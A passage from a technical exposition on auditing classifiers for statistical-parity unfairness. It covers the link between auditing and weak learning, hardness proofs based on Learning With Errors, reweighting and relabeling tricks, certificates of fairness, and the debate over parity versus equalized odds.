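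An accuracy of up to 1/2 + ε therefore does not by itself show unequal treatment. This limit is exact, because at a base rate of 1/2 + ε, guessing "accepted" for everyone achieves that accuracy even when there is no unfairness. At a base rate of 0.55, for example, a rule must be right more than 55% of the time before its accuracy alone is evidence of unequal treatment.

The table compares the bounds for a group with an unfairness of 0.10 and for a rule with an accuracy of 0.75. For the group, the published bound uses αβ = 0.10. The last comparison uses the product of the guaranteed size and the guaranteed deviation.

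| Largest distance of b from 1/2 (ε) | Accuracy guaranteed by unfairness 0.10: published | Same, from the identity | Unfairness guaranteed by accuracy 0.75: published | Same, from the identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.048 | 0.120 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

At ε = 0.05, the published bound on accuracy is below that of a coin flip, so it doesn't guarantee that a learner can do better than guessing. The bound becomes useless for every possible group once b is below about 0.42 or above about 0.58, because 3ε then exceeds b(1 − b), the maximum possible unfairness.

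The bound is loose partly because the appendix combines two worst cases that can't occur together. It first shows that the accuracy is at least b − 2ε + αβ, where the loss of 2ε arises only if b is 1/2 + ε. It then replaces b with 1/2 − ε, the lowest value in the interval. If b is 1/2 + ε, then b − 2ε is 1/2 − ε, so the total loss relative to 1/2 is ε instead of 3ε.

### Searching with costs

The base-rate condition comes from ranking groups by plain accuracy. An auditor can instead, as some rule-learning programs do, search directly for a large positive or negative c, the covariance between membership and acceptance. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, define unfairness as the absolute value of this covariance and allow any share of positive decisions.

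Kearns and colleagues also use this kind of search in an algorithm for training fair classifiers. The algorithm alternates between a learner that proposes a classifier and an auditor that looks for the group the classifier treats most unequally. The auditor's search is a cost-sensitive classification problem, in which each person has one cost for being in the group and another for being outside it, and the goal is to find the group with the lowest total cost.

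For statistical parity, the auditor can set the cost of leaving a person out of the group to zero. To find a disfavored group, the auditor sets the cost of including an accepted person to 1 − b and the cost of including a rejected person to −b, which is a reward. The total cost divided by the number of people is then c, so the group with the lowest total cost has the most negative c. To find a favored group, the auditor reverses the signs of the costs and searches again.

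In the example of 500 men and 500 women, the classifier accepted 200 men and no women, so b is 0.2. In the search for disfavored groups, each rejected woman adds 0.2 to the score. The 500 women together add 100, and dividing by 1,000 people gives an unfairness of 0.10. If the group included everyone, the 800 rejected people would add 160 and the 200 accepted people would subtract 160, for a total of zero. The constant guess therefore no longer has an advantage.

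Kearns and colleagues give the costs for false positives in the main text. In that case, only people with a negative true label count, and the false positive rate replaces b. An appendix gives the costs for statistical parity, adjusted for the deviation the audit permits. Neither search requires a base rate of one half.

They also show that cost-sensitive classification is equivalent to agnostic learning, up to a polynomial difference in running time. Adding the same amount to both of a person's costs doesn't change which group has the lowest total cost. In the search for a favored group, including an accepted person has cost −(1 − b) and omitting them has cost zero. Adding 1 − b to both changes these costs to zero and 1 − b. For a rejected person, including them has cost b and omitting them has cost zero. The auditor now has an ordinary learning problem in which mistakes on accepted people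 have weight 1 − b and mistakes on rejected people have weight b.

Accepted people make up a share b of the population, so their total weight is b(1 − b). Rejected people make up a share 1 − b, so their total weight is also b(1 − b). Accepted people are therefore exactly half of the weighted population, which satisfies the theorem's condition.

The auditor still needs an algorithm that can solve the weighted problem. Kearns and colleagues assume one in their proofs and use linear regression as a substitute in their experiments. Hsu and colleagues object that the substitute is not guaranteed to find the worst group, and changing the weights does not fix that.

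### Balanced accuracy

Dividing the weighted score by the total weight gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on accepted and rejected people. Of the accepted people, a share a + c/b are in the group. Of the rejected people, a share 1 − a + c/(1 − b) are outside it. The group size a cancels in the average, leaving

balanced accuracy = 1/2 + c/(2b(1 − b)).

For a given classifier, b is fixed, so balanced accuracy ranks groups in the same order as c. In the example, all 200 accepted people are men, and 500 of the 800 rejected people are women. The balanced accuracy of "is a man" is therefore the average of 1 and 0.625, or 0.8125. The next table compares this rule with two others that plain accuracy ranks above it.

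| Predict acceptance for | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.700 | 0.8125 | 0.10 |
| A group of ten, two of them accepted | 0.794 | 0.5000 | 0 |
| Nobody | 0.800 | 0.5000 | 0 |

An auditor whose learning software doesn't accept weights can balance the data by discarding people. Keeping all 200 accepted men and a random quarter of the 800 rejected people leaves about 75 rejected men and 125 rejected women. The rule "is a man" is then right for 200 accepted men and 125 rejected women, which is 325 of 400 people, or 0.8125 again. But this shrinks the sample by more than half, and by even more when acceptance is rarer.

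The theorem holds at any base rate b between 0 and 1 if the learner works on the balanced data. A balanced accuracy of 1/2 + t corresponds to an unfairness of exactly 2b(1 − b)t, so a learner with margins s and t becomes an auditor with tolerances 2b(1 − b)s and 2b(1 − b)t, and the conversion loses no constant factor in either direction.

The conversion depends on b, so an auditor can't apply one cutoff for balanced accuracy to every classifier. The same tolerance of 0.02 corresponds to quite different scores:

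| Base rate b | Balanced accuracy at an unfairness of 0.02 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.540 |
| 0.20 | 0.563 |
| 0.10 | 0.611 |
| 0.05 | 0.711 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.60 corresponds to an unfairness of 0.05 at a base rate of one half, which fails this audit, but only 0.0095 at a base rate of 0.05, which passes. The classifier with the lower base rate accepts so few people that even a very uneven distribution of acceptances affects only a small share of the population, so it isn't necessarily treating people more equally in relative terms.

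### Learners that need a particular population

Weighting or discarding people changes the distribution of their attributes as well as the share of acceptances. Some learning algorithms have guarantees only for particular distributions, such as attributes that follow a bell curve, so those guarantees may no longer apply. Hsu and colleagues raise this problem about boosting, a technique that improves weak learners by repeatedly reweighting the data. Their search at fixed group sizes avoids this problem because it needs no reweighting.

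Huang and Juba study homogeneous halfspaces, which are groups of people for whom a weighted sum of attributes is above zero. If the attributes follow a standard normal distribution, centered on zero, every such group contains exactly half of the population. Then a = 1/2, so the product (a − 1/2)(b − 1/2) is zero and membership accuracy is 1/2 + 2c for any base rate. The theorem therefore holds for these groups without weights or a condition on b.

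For other classes, the auditor can change labels instead of weights. If b is below 1/2, the auditor relabels each rejected person as accepted with probability (1 − 2b)/(2 − 2b), regardless of their attributes. On average, half of the labels are then "accepted", while the people and their attributes are unchanged. Relabeling shrinks every group's deviation by the same factor, so the order of the groups by unfairness doesn't change. The expected accuracy against the new labels is 1/2 + c/(1 − b).

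In the example, the probability is 0.375. About 112 of the 300 rejected men and 188 of the 500 rejected women receive the label "accepted". The rule "is a man" then matches the new labels for about 625 of 1,000 people, compared with 500 for any rule with no unfairness. Its margin over a coin flip is 0.125, compared with 0.3125 when the data is balanced, so relabeling preserves the distribution but weakens the signal.

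### From an auditor back to a learner

The half of the theorem that turns an auditor into a learner also holds without the base-rate condition if the class includes a rule that covers everyone and one that covers nobody. Casacuberta and colleagues make a similar assumption about their classes.

The learner first estimates the base rate b. If b is far from one half, a constant guess beats a coin flip, and the learner returns it. If b is close to one half, the learner calls the auditor, and the bounds for small ε apply.

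Suppose the auditor detects any unfairness above 0.06 and then returns a group with unfairness above 0.03, and some rule predicts the decisions with accuracy 0.65. If b differs from one half by at least 0.03, the constant guess has accuracy of at least 0.53. If b is closer to one half, the rule's group has unfairness above (0.15 − 0.03)/2 = 0.06, so the auditor must return a group. That group or its complement has accuracy above 0.50 + 2 × 0.03 − 0.03 = 0.53. Either way, the learner beats a coin flip by at least 0.03, apart from sampling error in its estimate of b. An efficient auditor would therefore give an efficient weak learner even when the decisions are far from evenly split.

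## Proofs that some audits cannot be done quickly

An efficient auditor would give an efficient weak learner, so efficient auditing is impossible wherever efficient weak learning is. Kearns and colleagues use this link to apply known results about learning to the problem of auditing. They show in Theorem 3.6 that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can audit every population for statistical parity when the groups are conjunctions or halfspaces. Polynomial time means running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of attributes.

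### The learning results behind the theorem

For conjunctions, the theorem rests on a 2012 result by Feldman, Guruswami, Raghavendra and Wu. They proved that even when some conjunction, such as "black, female and over 60", correctly predicts 99% of the decisions in a data set, finding a rule that predicts just 51% of them is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems, such as finding optimal schedules, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. The result still holds if 99% and 51% are replaced by figures arbitrarily close to 100% and 50%.

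The problem stays NP-hard even if the learner may return any halfspace instead of a conjunction. This matters because the complement of the group an auditor returns may be the better predictor, and the complement of a conjunction is a halfspace.

Guessing the same decision for everyone also counts as a halfspace. If the base rate were below 0.49 or above 0.51, guessing the more common decision would be right more than 51% of the time. The hard cases must therefore have base rates between 0.49 and 0.51. Applying the accuracy identity to the result shows that, in these cases, some group has an unfairness of at least 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25, yet no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a group with an unfairness above 0.01.

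For halfspaces, Kearns and colleagues also rely on a 2011 paper by Diakonikolas, O'Donnell, Servedio and Wu. It proves a similar gap when some halfspace predicts almost all the decisions, even if the learner may return a rule that also gives weight to products of two attributes.

These worst-case results show that every efficient algorithm fails on some population, not that any particular data set is hard. Kearns and colleagues point out that methods such as logistic regression often work well on learning problems that are intractable in the worst case. Their equivalence applies to each data set separately, so a method that solves the learning problem on one data set also solves the audit there.

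The difficulty also appears only as the number of attributes grows. A conjunction can require a yes-or-no attribute, exclude it or ignore it, so 18 attributes give 3^18, or about 387 million, conjunctions. A computer can check these one by one, but 50 attributes give about 7 × 10^23, which is far too many to check. If the auditor considers only conjunctions of up to three of the 50 attributes, there are 161,800 groups to check. With the length limited, the number of groups grows only polynomially, and the theorem doesn't apply.

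### Base rates far from one half

The hard cases have base rates near one half, but the following derivation shows that a classifier that accepts 10% of applicants is, in general, no easier to audit.

Take a classifier with a base rate of 1/2, and choose a lower base rate b′. Build a second classifier that rejects everyone the first one rejects, but keeps each acceptance only with probability 2b′, using a separate coin flip for each person. If the first classifier accepts a share r of some group, the second accepts a share 2b′r. The second classifier's base rate is 2b′ × 1/2 = b′, and its unfairness toward a group of size a is

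a × |2b′r − b′| = 2b′ × a × |r − 1/2|.

Every group's unfairness therefore shrinks by the same factor, 2b′.

In the race-and-gender example, where the classifier accepts all black men and white women, lowering the base rate to 0.1 means keeping each acceptance with probability 0.2. Out of 1,000 people, about 50 black men and 50 white women are still accepted. The unfairness toward black women falls from 0.125 to 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025.

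Suppose someone has an efficient auditor for classifiers with base rate b′. To audit a classifier that accepts half of all people, they can flip the coins themselves, change the decisions in their sample accordingly, and run the auditor with both tolerances multiplied by 2b′. If the auditor returns a group, that group's unfairness under the original decisions is 1/(2b′) times as large, so it exceeds the original tolerance. For a fixed b′, this increases the running time by at most a polynomial factor. An efficient auditor at base rate b′ would therefore give an efficient auditor at one half, which the theorem rules out. For b′ above one half, the same argument works if the second classifier keeps every acceptance and keeps each rejection with probability 2(1 − b′).

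The second classifier is legitimate because the model of Kearns and colleagues allows random decisions. The last digits of an application number could also replace the coin, since the classifier may use features that the auditor can't see.

At a base rate of 0.1, this construction turns an unfairness of 0.24 into 0.048, while the largest possible unfairness is 0.09. We can get hard cases closer to the maximum by instead reweighting the population so that each rejected person counts nine times as much as each accepted person. This multiplies every group's unfairness by 4b′(1 − b′), or 0.36, so 0.24 becomes about 0.086. Unlike flipping coins, however, reweighting also changes the distribution of attributes.

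An extreme base rate makes an audit easy if the largest possible unfairness, b′(1 − b′), is below the tolerance. For example, a classifier that accepts 5% of people can't have an unfairness above 0.0475, so an auditor can pass it at a tolerance of 0.05 without checking any groups.

### Searching one group size at a time

Real populations might be easier to audit than the worst case. Hsu and colleagues study people whose attributes follow a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution and ask whether auditing halfspaces becomes efficient. They avoid reweighting the data because that would change the distribution.

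Instead, they use the search from the worked counts, which compares only groups of the same size. Among groups of the same size, raising membership accuracy by 0.02 raises the signed unfairness c by 0.01, whatever the base rate. The auditor runs the learner twice at each size, once for favored groups and once for disfavored ones.

The auditor can't try every possible group size, but doesn't need to. If the tolerance is 0.05, a group smaller than 5% of the population can't fail the audit, and neither can its complement. Sizes from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01 are enough, which takes 182 runs of the learner. By the bound of Hsu and colleagues, skipping the sizes in between lowers the unfairness found by at most 0.02. If the learner's accuracy is within 0.02 of the best possible, that can lower it by up to another 0.01.

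The bound on the loss from the gaps is more than twice as large as it needs to be. The proof moves a halfspace's threshold to reach the nearest size in the series, adding or removing at most 1% of the population. Adding accepted people changes c by their share of the population times 1 − b, and adding rejected people changes it by their share times −b. At a base rate of 0.2, the loss is therefore at most 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008.

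This method reduces auditing to learning halfspaces of a fixed size, but the auditor still needs a learner with a small error. Hsu and colleagues knew of no learner that was accurate enough for general halfspaces, even on Gaussian data. They also proved a limit on how accurate an efficient auditor can be, assuming that a problem from cryptography is hard.

### Learning With Errors

The problem is called Learning With Errors. Someone picks a list of secret whole numbers and publishes approximate equations about them. Only the remainder after division by a fixed number counts. Suppose the secrets are 3 and 5 and the divisor is 17. With multipliers 4 and 9, the sum is 4 × 3 + 9 × 5 = 57, which leaves a remainder of 6. The published equation might give 7 instead, because it includes a small random error.

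Anyone could find the secrets by ordinary algebra if the equations had no errors, but the usual method fails when they do, because combining equations also combines their errors. The problem used here is only to tell whether the published remainders come from such equations or are purely random. The assumption is that, with d secret numbers, no algorithm can do this in time 2^(d^0.99), or with any other exponent below 1 in place of 0.99.

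Huang and Juba describe the support for this assumption. In 2009, Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for Learning With Errors would give an efficient quantum algorithm for estimating the length of the shortest vector in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Peikert proved a version for ordinary computers that same year. The fastest known algorithm for the lattice problem takes time exponential in the dimension.

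### Stripes that look like coin flips

Hsu and colleagues turn this problem into an audit. Their classifier gives each person a score, using a secret weight for each attribute. It divides the range of scores into narrow stripes and accepts everyone in every second stripe, apart from a little noise at the edges. The base rate is 1/2. Anyone who knows the weights can see the stripes immediately. Without the weights, telling these decisions from coin flips is a continuous form of Learning With Errors, which other researchers had already shown to be as hard as the original problem.

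If the decisions are coin flips, every group has an unfairness of zero. If they come from stripes, some halfspace has a positive unfairness. To prove this, Hsu and colleagues take one group with scores above a certain point and another with scores below a slightly higher point. Together the groups include everyone, and they overlap only in a thin slice inside an accepting stripe. Their values of c add up to the value for the whole population, which is zero, plus the value for the slice, where the classifier accepts almost everyone. At least one of the two groups must therefore have an unfairness proportional to the width of the stripes.

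An auditor that could reliably detect this unfairness would distinguish stripes from coin flips and so solve Learning With Errors. It would not need to name a group to do this, so the hardness result also covers non-constructive audits, which answer only yes or no.

In the hard cases, the stripes become narrower as the number of attributes, d, grows. If Learning With Errors is hard, then for any constant c > 1/2, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a halfspace whose unfairness is within 1/(log d)^c of the worst halfspace's. Under the same assumption, no such algorithm can always find a halfspace with a fixed fraction of the worst one's unfairness, or even a fraction that shrinks polynomially with d.

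The coin-flip construction extends these results to other base rates. It lowers the acceptance rate of random decisions while keeping them random, leaves the attributes Gaussian and multiplies the unfairness from the stripes by 2b′. For any fixed base rate, that factor doesn't depend on the number of attributes, so the limits stay the same apart from constants.

### Groups that are always half the population

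Hsu and colleagues also have a positive result, for homogeneous halfspaces. On Gaussian data these groups always contain half the population, so the auditor needs to consider only one group size. The paper builds its auditor from a 2021 learning algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues. The auditor comes within any chosen error ε of the worst group's unfairness, and for a fixed ε its running time is polynomial in the number of attributes.

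However, the exponent in that polynomial grows as ε shrinks. Even if it were only 1/ε, an error of 0.05 would mean a running time of d^20, or about 10^34 steps for 50 attributes. The result shows that a polynomial-time audit exists in principle, but it doesn't give a practical method.

The 2024 hardness proof left open whether a much smaller error was possible for these groups, because its two overlapping halfspaces can't both have a threshold of zero. Huang and Juba settled this in 2026 by showing that a single halfspace with the secret weights and a threshold of zero is enough for the proof.

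This happens because a normal distribution has fewer people farther from its center. Suppose the classifier accepts people in the first stripe above zero, rejects those in the next, and so on. Each accepted stripe contains slightly more people than the rejected stripe after it, and these small differences all favor people with positive scores. Huang and Juba write the stripes as a sum of sine waves to prove that the differences add up to a large enough total. If each pair of stripes is a tenth of a standard deviation wide and there is no noise, the classifier accepts about 51% of people with positive scores and 49% of the rest. The unfairness is about 0.005.

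For homogeneous halfspaces, an efficient auditor can therefore reach any fixed error. If Learning With Errors is hard, though, it can't reach an error that shrinks faster than about 1/√(log d). Both results can hold because the unfairness in the hard cases shrinks as the number of attributes, d, grows. With a fixed error of 0.02, an auditor must find a group with an unfairness of at least 0.03 if the worst group has 0.05, but it may return a group with no unfairness if the worst group has 0.01. For the same reason, no efficient auditor can guarantee finding a group with a fraction of the worst group's unfairness.

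A small gap remains between these results. Huang and Juba report that the best known learning algorithms take quasi-polynomial time to reach an error of about 1/√(log d), meaning that the running time is a power of d whose exponent grows slowly with d.

The limit 1/√(log d) also falls very slowly. Ignoring constants, it is 0.51 for 50 attributes and 0.27 for a million, and it drops below 0.25, the largest possible unfairness, only at about nine million attributes. The proofs don't specify the constants, so these numbers aren't thresholds for real audits. The theorem describes how difficulty grows as the number of attributes becomes very large, so an auditor with 50 attributes can't use it to judge whether a tolerance of 0.02 is realistic.

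### Recent attacks on the assumption

All the limits for Gaussian data depend on the Learning With Errors problem. In November 2026, news came out that the AI company Anthropic had found a much faster quantum algorithm for some structured versions of this problem, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). In those versions, the multipliers in the equations follow an algebraic pattern that makes encryption more efficient.

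The hardness proofs for auditing use the unstructured version, in which the multipliers are independent and random. Anthropic reported no better attack on that version by ordinary or quantum computers. CIRG adds that other findings by the company strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices.

Some new attacks on structured versions run on ordinary computers and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation written largely by ChatGPT, obtains a running time of roughly 2^(n/√(log n)) in a simple case with n secret numbers. For large n, this is still much longer than 2^(n^0.99). Even if a similar attack worked on the unstructured version, it would not contradict the assumption behind the auditing results.

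### What an audit that finds nothing can certify

Anyone can check a certificate of unfairness by counting, but when an audit finds nothing, the conclusion depends on the guarantee behind the search. If an algorithm is guaranteed to find a group whose unfairness is within 0.02 of the worst group's, and the group it returns has an unfairness of 0.01, then no group in the class exceeds 0.03, apart from sampling error. A heuristic with no guarantee, such as linear regression, gives no such upper limit.

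Hsu and colleagues warn auditors against treating a commercial optimization program's failure to find an unfair group as proof that none exists. These programs get much of their speed from rounded arithmetic and complicated shortcuts for skipping parts of the search, and both can lead a program to report wrongly that there is no solution. Making these programs both fast and fully reliable is still a research problem.

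Another weakness of the guarantee for homogeneous halfspaces is that it assumes Gaussian data. If the attributes follow another distribution, the algorithm may miss an unfair group without any warning. Hsu and colleagues suggest combining the audit with 2023 tests by Rubinfeld and Vasilyan and by Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari. These tests check only the properties that the learning algorithm relies on, rather than whether the data are Gaussian. For example, they compare averages of products of attributes with the values a normal distribution would give. If the data pass and the audit finds no significant unfairness, the auditor can certify that the classifier is fair to the groups in the class.

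Many protected attributes would fail such a test. If sex is coded as +1 and −1 and the population is evenly split, the average of its fourth power is 1, while for a standard normal attribute it is 3. Even a pass would cover only groups that make up half the population, not a smaller group with a high score on the same attributes. With a few dozen yes-or-no attributes, an auditor can instead check every short conjunction. The resulting guarantee covers only those conjunctions, but it doesn't depend on the distribution or on a cryptographic assumption.

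## Accuracy against true outcomes

Developers usually report outcome accuracy, the share of decisions that match people's true labels. Unlike membership accuracy, it doesn't depend on who belongs to which group, so it has no fixed relationship to unfairness, even when the base rate is one half.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants are qualified. A classifier that accepts everyone is right about those 800, so it is 80% accurate, and its unfairness is zero. A second classifier rejects 100 members of a 200-person group and accepts everyone else. Of the 100 people rejected, 50 are unqualified, and the table assumes that the group has no other unqualified members.

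| | Qualified | Unqualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted group members | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Rejected group members | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Everyone else (all accepted) | 650 | 150 | 800 |
| All applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

This classifier is right about the 750 qualified people it accepts and the 50 unqualified people it rejects, so it is also 80% accurate. But it accepts 50% of the group and 100% of everyone else. The base rate b is 0.9, and the unfairness u is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, close to the maximum of 0.09 for that base rate.

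Changing an acceptance to a rejection loses one correct decision if the applicant is qualified and gains one if the applicant is unqualified. Changing equal numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants from acceptance to rejection therefore leaves accuracy the same, even if they all come from one group.

The group in the table has a slightly lower outcome rate than everyone else (75% against 81%), but the same thing can happen when outcome rates are equal. Suppose 80% of applicants are qualified, both in a 250-person group and among the other 750. A classifier that rejects the whole group and classifies everyone else correctly is right about 750 people outside the group and 50 inside it. Its accuracy is again 80%, and its unfairness is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15.

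### When outcome rates differ

Perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee parity either. A perfect classifier accepts exactly the qualified people, so each group's acceptance rate equals its outcome rate. For a group that makes up a fraction a of the population, the unfairness is then a(1 − a) times the difference between its outcome rate and everyone else's.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) report in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women in Adult, a set of 1994 US census records often used in fairness research, earned at least $50,000, and that men make up 67.3% of the records. A classifier that predicted every income correctly would have an unfairness of 0.673 × 0.327 × 0.197, or about 0.043, so it would fail an audit with a tolerance of 0.02.

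Conversely, a classifier that accepts two groups at the same rate must make errors if their outcome rates differ. Zhao and Gordon prove that its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between those outcome rates.

The proof starts with a single group. If 31% of its members are qualified and the classifier accepts 20%, it must wrongly reject at least 11% of them. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its outcome rate and its acceptance rate. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two outcome rates, e₁ and e₂ the error rates, and r the shared acceptance rate. Then

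e₁ + e₂ ≥ |p₁ − r| + |r − p₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

The last step follows from the triangle inequality, |p₁ − p₂| ≤ |p₁ − r| + |r − p₂|. On Adult, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 0.197, so at least one of them is 0.098 or higher.

The theorem gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. Zhao and Gordon point out that overall error can therefore stay small while a minority has a large error rate. For example, a classifier could judge every man in Adult correctly and accept 31% of women, including all those with high incomes. Its error rate would be 0.197 for women but only 0.327 × 0.197, or 0.064, overall, because women make up 32.7% of the dataset. The mistakes would all be wrongful acceptances, which benefit the women who receive them.

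When parity is only approximate, the minimum error falls by the size of the remaining gap in acceptance rates. An audit with tolerance γ allows a gap of up to γ/(a(1 − a)). On Adult, a tolerance of 0.02 allows a gap of about 0.09, so the error rates of a classifier that passes must still add up to at least 0.106.

### Whether parity is the right standard

Critics object that statistical parity can rule out a perfect classifier. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) warns that parity may make a classifier much less useful when outcome rates differ between groups. Its alternative, accuracy parity, requires equal error rates across groups, so a perfect classifier always satisfies it. *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (2017) calls statistical parity "a very strong notion of fairness" that may not make sense when outcome rates differ.

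Parity can also be too weak. Suppose half of all men and half of all women are qualified, and a classifier accepts the qualified men and the unqualified women. It satisfies parity because it accepts half of each group, but it is wrong about every woman.

A rival criterion, equalized odds, would catch this. It requires the classifier to accept qualified people at the same rate in every group, and likewise unqualified people. Call these two rates t and f. A group with outcome rate p then has an acceptance rate of

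f + p(t − f),

so the gap in acceptance rates between two groups is the difference in their outcome rates times (t − f). If outcome rates differ, the gap is zero only when t = f, which means that being qualified has no effect on anyone's chances.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach the same conclusion and illustrate it with an imaginary bank. Among the bank's mortgage applicants, 2,000 of the 6,000 experienced workers and 200 of the 2,000 young workers would repay on time. In one scenario, the bank selects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't, in both groups. This selection satisfies parity and equalized odds but is no better than a lottery. Its decisions are correct for 59% of applicants, while rejecting everyone would be correct for 72.5%.

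Bargh and colleagues at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security say parity is popular in legal frameworks because reliable true labels are lacking. They still urge auditors to compare outcome rates before relying on parity.

Foulds and colleagues defend parity for groups with similar potential. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) argues that parity is the right criterion exactly when biased measurement or injustice makes groups with equal potential look or become unequal. In its hiring example, two groups are born with the same average potential for sales work, but members of the poorer group more often have to take odd jobs instead of unpaid internships and so become less qualified. The difference in qualifications is real, but the paper treats it as unjust and proposes enforcing parity to correct it.

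Biased measurement also changes the meaning of Zhao and Gordon's theorem, because errors in the theorem are disagreements with the recorded labels. Suppose half of each group is truly qualified, but the records wrongly list some qualified members of one group as unqualified, which lowers its recorded outcome rate to 30%. A classifier that accepted exactly the qualified people would satisfy parity. Measured against the records, its error rate in that group would be 20%, the full amount the theorem requires, even though every decision was right.

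*How to be fair?* (2024) gives a way to check whether biased labels could explain a difference between groups. The method calculates, for each group, the range of true outcome rates that could have produced the recorded data. In one example the ranges are 1/3 to 5/6 and 1/6 to 2/3, which overlap, so the groups could have the same true rate. Overlap shows only that this explanation is possible, and an auditor would need other evidence to show that the labels are biased.

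Conditional statistical parity is a compromise. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes it as requiring equal acceptance rates only among people with the same "legitimate" attributes. The disagreement then becomes about which attributes are legitimate. In the sales example, an employer who treats internships as legitimate could satisfy the criterion while hiring fewer people from the poorer group.

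### A limit on loss when outcome rates are equal

Parity and accuracy don't conflict in a population where outcome rates are equal across groups. Kang and colleagues therefore evaluate a classifier on hypothetical populations of this kind. Their certificate is an upper limit on the classifier's average loss, such as its error rate, that holds for every such population within a chosen Hellinger distance of the training data. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

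The simpler version of the method assumes that only the sizes of the cells defined by group and true label can change in the population. Two groups and two labels give four cells, and the auditor needs only the size and average loss of each. Standard optimization software can then find the worst mix of cells.

The classifier that rejects 100 members of the 200-person group has an error rate of 20% in the original population. Within a distance of 0.1, that rate can rise to about 30%. In this worst population, about 19% of people belong to the group, and about 68% of people are qualified both in the group and outside it. The classifier that accepts everyone has a higher limit, about 32%, because it is wrong about every unqualified person. The classifier with an unfairness of 0.08 therefore gets a better certificate than the one with none.

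Kang and colleagues prove that if the error rate is at most ε in every cell of a population with equal outcome rates, the groups' acceptance rates in that population differ by at most ε. This bound doesn't carry over to the original population. A perfect classifier has an ε of zero, but on Adult its acceptance rates for men and women would differ by 0.197. In an appendix, Kang and colleagues warn that their certificate may not imply fairness by other criteria.

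The method gives no certificate if no population within the chosen distance has equal outcome rates. In the example, the nearest such population is about 0.02 away. Kang and colleagues interpret a missing certificate as a sign that a model trained on such skewed data is generally unfair. However, the distance to the nearest population with equal outcome rates depends only on the data, so even a perfect classifier would get no certificate.

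A more general version also lets the mix of people within each cell change. It requires a loss with a known maximum and a limit on how much each cell can change. Kang and colleagues tested both versions with small neural networks on six data sets, including Adult, and compared the certificates with the losses on 30,000 generated populations. The simpler version's certified bound was usually close to the worst loss they found, while the general version's was looser.

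### Limits from group totals

An outsider may not have individual decisions to examine. *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics* (Sabato and Yom-Tov, 2026) describes a method that needs only each group's share of the population, its outcome rate and its acceptance rate. These figures are enough to calculate u directly. They don't show which people the classifier accepts, so the method can only bound the classifier's accuracy and its compliance with equalized odds.

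In their example, two regions each contain half of the population. In the first, 30% of people have a positive label and the classifier accepts 50%. In the second, both figures are 70%. The classifier could make no errors in the second region and wrongly accept 20% of the people in the first, for an overall error rate of 10%.

If the classifier satisfies equalized odds, however, its error rate must be much higher. The earlier formula gives f + 0.3(t − f) = 0.5 and f + 0.7(t − f) = 0.7. The only solution is t = 0.85 and f = 0.35, which makes the overall error rate 25%. A developer therefore couldn't truthfully advertise both equalized odds and 90% accuracy.

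For classifiers that violate equalized odds, Sabato and Yom-Tov measure unfairness as the smallest share of the population that the classifier treats differently from a common baseline. For the classifier that rejects 100 of 1,000 applicants, all from one group, the baseline is to accept everyone and unfairness is 10%. In the two-region example, the solution with a 10% error rate also has 10% unfairness, while the solution with a 25% error rate has none. Their algorithm finds the lowest weighted average of error and unfairness that the group figures allow, for any choice of weights.

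The formula also shows that a classifier that satisfies equalized odds can't have a larger gap in acceptance rates than in outcome rates, because t − f can't exceed 1. In the example with 800 qualified applicants, the acceptance gap is 50 percentage points and the outcome gap is about 6, so the difference in qualifications can't account for the unequal treatment.

Sabato and Yom-Tov trained a classifier on the records of over 5,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and it also fails this test. It predicted that 51.6% of Black defendants and 28.2% of white defendants would reoffend, while the recorded rates were 54.6% and 38.0%. The predicted rates differ by 23.4 percentage points and the recorded rates by 16.6, so the classifier's error rates must differ by race. Based on the group figures alone, their measure indicates that the classifier treats at least 3.3% of defendants differently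 from the baseline. The true figure, calculated from individual records, is 10.4%.

The limits are usually more informative with more groups. Sabato and Yom-Tov built over 800 classifiers from 1990 US census data and grouped people by the state they worked in. The median lower limit was 48% of the true unfairness for linear classifiers and 23% for decision trees. Two groups give only two equations for the two unknowns t and f, so a fair solution often exists even if the classifier is unfair. For one classifier on Adult, with people grouped by sex, the lower limit was 0.5% and the true unfairness was 5.1%.

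The method also relies on accurate outcome rates for groups that don't overlap, such as states. Published statistics are unlikely to include these rates for every combination of many attributes.

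## What a passed audit guarantees: tolerance and sample size

An audit with tolerance γ passes a classifier if no group in the class has an unfairness u above γ. Even if the auditor can check every group and knows every acceptance rate exactly, a classifier that passes may reject every member of a large group. This is because u is group size times deviation, and the deviation of a disfavored group can't exceed the base rate b.

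### How large an excluded group can be

If a classifier rejects everyone in a group of size a, the group's acceptance rate is zero and its deviation is b. Its unfairness is therefore

u = a × |0 − b| = ab.

The audit passes if ab is at most γ, so the excluded group can be as large as γ/b.

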